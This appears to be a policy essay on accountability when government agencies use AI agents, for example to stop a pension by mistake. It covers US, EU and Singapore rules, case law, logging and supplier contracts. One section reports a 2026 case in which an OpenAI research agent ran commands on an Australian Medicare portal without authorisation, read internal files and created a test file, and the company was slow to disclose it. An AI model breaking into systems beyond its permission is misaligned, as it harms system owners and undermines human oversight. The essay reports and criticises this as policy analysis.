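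The Biden memorandum already used the phrase "a principal basis" to define AI that affects rights, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out. But that memorandum's list of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is an easier test to meet. OMB now applies "a principal basis" to the list as well. The article "a" matters too, because a decision can have more than one principal basis. An agency that asks whether the AI was *the* principal basis applies a stricter test than OMB wrote.

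Friedler suggested asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That is easier to answer, but it could also cover a tool that only transcribes a pensioner's phone call. It would be better to measure how much the output changes decisions. If clerks accept 98% of an agent's recommendations to stop a pension, the agent may be right, or the clerks may not be checking. The agency could give clerks a random sample of the same files without the recommendation. If they still stop 98% of the pensions, the agent is changing few decisions. If they stop only 70%, its output accounts for about 28 stops in every 100 files.

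The wording is easier to exploit when agents work in a chain. An agency could describe the records agent as clerical support because it only looked up a number, even though its choice determined whose pension stopped. Agencies should therefore apply the test to the whole chain.

#### Missing information about safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. These gaps do not prove that the safeguards themselves were absent, and agencies first had to post the inventories in January 2026, before the deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop reported that around that deadline, several agencies added detail and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses, so a later count could improve without any change in how people are treated.

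Complete answers would not reveal much either. OMB's form includes a question about whether an appeal process exists, but none about how many people used it, how long they waited or how many won. An office could truthfully answer yes even if its appeal form requires a reference number that Mrs Lopez doesn't have.

### The EU and Singapore

The EU AI Act covers private companies as well as public bodies. Its high-risk category includes AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or stop essential benefits. It also includes AI safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment, for example by monitoring water pressure. Software used only for cyber security is not a safety component. An agent that closes unused office accounts would therefore probably fall outside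 the high-risk category, even if it could disable a water company's backup control server.

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act specifically mentions the risk that these overseers will rely too much on the output. People affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output have the right to ask for an explanation of the AI's role, except when the system is used in infrastructure.

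The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027. The Act also has a version of the "principal basis" problem, because it exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, though not systems that profile people.

EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the restriction would still apply to a pension office if a clerk merely approved what its automated system recommended.

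In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agents. Organisations following it should assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. The framework is the only one of the three regimes written around tools, permissions and approval points, but it is voluntary and gives Mrs Lopez no right of appeal.

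| Regime | IT management | Procurement | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum, federal agencies | Safety-critical functions and access to benefit systems; most help-desk work left out | Not among the presumed uses | Benefit decisions; most general answers left out |
| EU AI Act, public and private bodies | Safety components of infrastructure; most office IT left out | Not listed as high-risk | Benefit decisions are high-risk; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
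| Singapore framework, voluntary | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Procurement is the clearest omission from the binding rules. A supplier who loses a contract because of an agent's error has to rely on purchasing law, including the rules on who may sign.

### When a chatbot gives wrong advice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and stated this on another page of its website. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this argument, saying it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded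 Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a statement by a private company's chatbot rather than an agent's action. There has been no well-known comparable ruling since on a public body's chatbot or agent. Older cases suggest that someone who relies on a government agency's wrong answer may do worse in court than Moffatt did.

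In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They described an outdated rule, and following it cost him six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because an official's wrong advice cannot authorise a payment that Congress has not authorised. Courts are unlikely to treat a chatbot's wrong advice as more binding on the government than an employee's.

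Automation can also raise doubts about whether anyone made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a template system to produce a letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter did not bind the tax office, because no official had decided to waive the interest. An agency could make the same argument about a letter written by an AI agent. If the argument succeeded, the recipient might be unable to hold the agency to the letter or to appeal, because there would be no decision to appeal against.

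Mrs Lopez is in a stronger position than the welder because the law entitles her to the pension and she doesn't have to prove that she relied on anyone's advice.

Suppliers may also face claims directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

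### The Medicare portal and late notice

A person or agency can act on an error only after learning of it. In one 2026 case, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI, not the government, was using the agent. It was for internal research on medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The dates below come mostly from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

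| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
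| 24 September | Australia learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |

The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and ministers described the impact as minor.

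ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI told the government it had spent the weeks after August "validating and investigating the facts". The company then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Services Australia's security team noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard eight days after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

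At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, including some non-public data, on at least five Australian government websites.

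If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, or the nine days it took for the news to pass through the government.

#### What Australia has agreed to do

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish its findings. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" for AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes'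 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

Responsibility for the breach is also unresolved. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article Head Topics reposted from another outlet.

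The review recommended considering an offence of "failure to prevent", which could avoid the problem of intent. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With an equivalent offence for AI, a trial would focus on the company's precautions rather than on what anyone intended the agent to do.

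As announced, the reporting duty would fall on AI companies. If a pension office discovered that its own agents had mistaken 50 people for dead, the duty might not require the office to notify them.

### What an adequate record contains

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend one combined log of all exchanges between agents, with tool calls and their results in a form that people can read. They also want agents to cite the source of important information, and organisations to record every grant of permission from one agent to another. For the stopped pension, a record that could settle the case would contain at least the following:

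| What to record | In Mrs Lopez's case |
|---|---|
| One case number for all agents | Links the hospital's report to the stopped payment |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Shows what the records agent was supposed to do with two matches |
| What each agent read | The full date of birth, and both women's records |
| Each tool call and its result | The request to stop the pension, and the time it took effect |
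| Authority | The rule applied, and who or what requested each step |
| Human review | Who approved the stop, what the screen showed, and for how long |
| Notice and correction | Where the letter went, what the office owes her, and who else received the false report of her death |

The record should include what the agent read and did, not only the model's own explanation. If an agency's agents take 5,000 actions a day and each action needs half a megabyte of storage, a year's records take up about 900 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Finding the relevant entries is harder than storing them, which is why the shared case number matters.

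The agency also has to keep the record long enough for errors to come to light. The EU AI Act generally requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Mrs Lopez would notice a missing pension within weeks, but she might take years to notice that an agent had set it $10 a month too low.

### What supplier contracts must secure

A supplier may hold much of this record on its own computers, so the agency needs a right to it before anything goes wrong. OMB encourages agencies to consider contract terms on monitoring performance, keeping rights to government data and avoiding dependence on one vendor. It also wants contracts to stop suppliers from training commercial products on that data without permission. For agents, a contract should add several terms:

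- Complete logs in a format the agency can read without the supplier's software, including after the contract ends.
- Notice before the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools.
- Notice of incidents within a fixed number of hours, to a named contact who is on duty, even if the facts are incomplete.
- Help with appeals and investigations, including access to the version of the system that handled the disputed case.
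- A clear division of the cost of finding and compensating everyone affected.

The contract should also let the agency restart a payment at once, without waiting for the supplier to accept blame. Otherwise Mrs Lopez could go without her pension while two organisations argue over which agent confused her with someone else.
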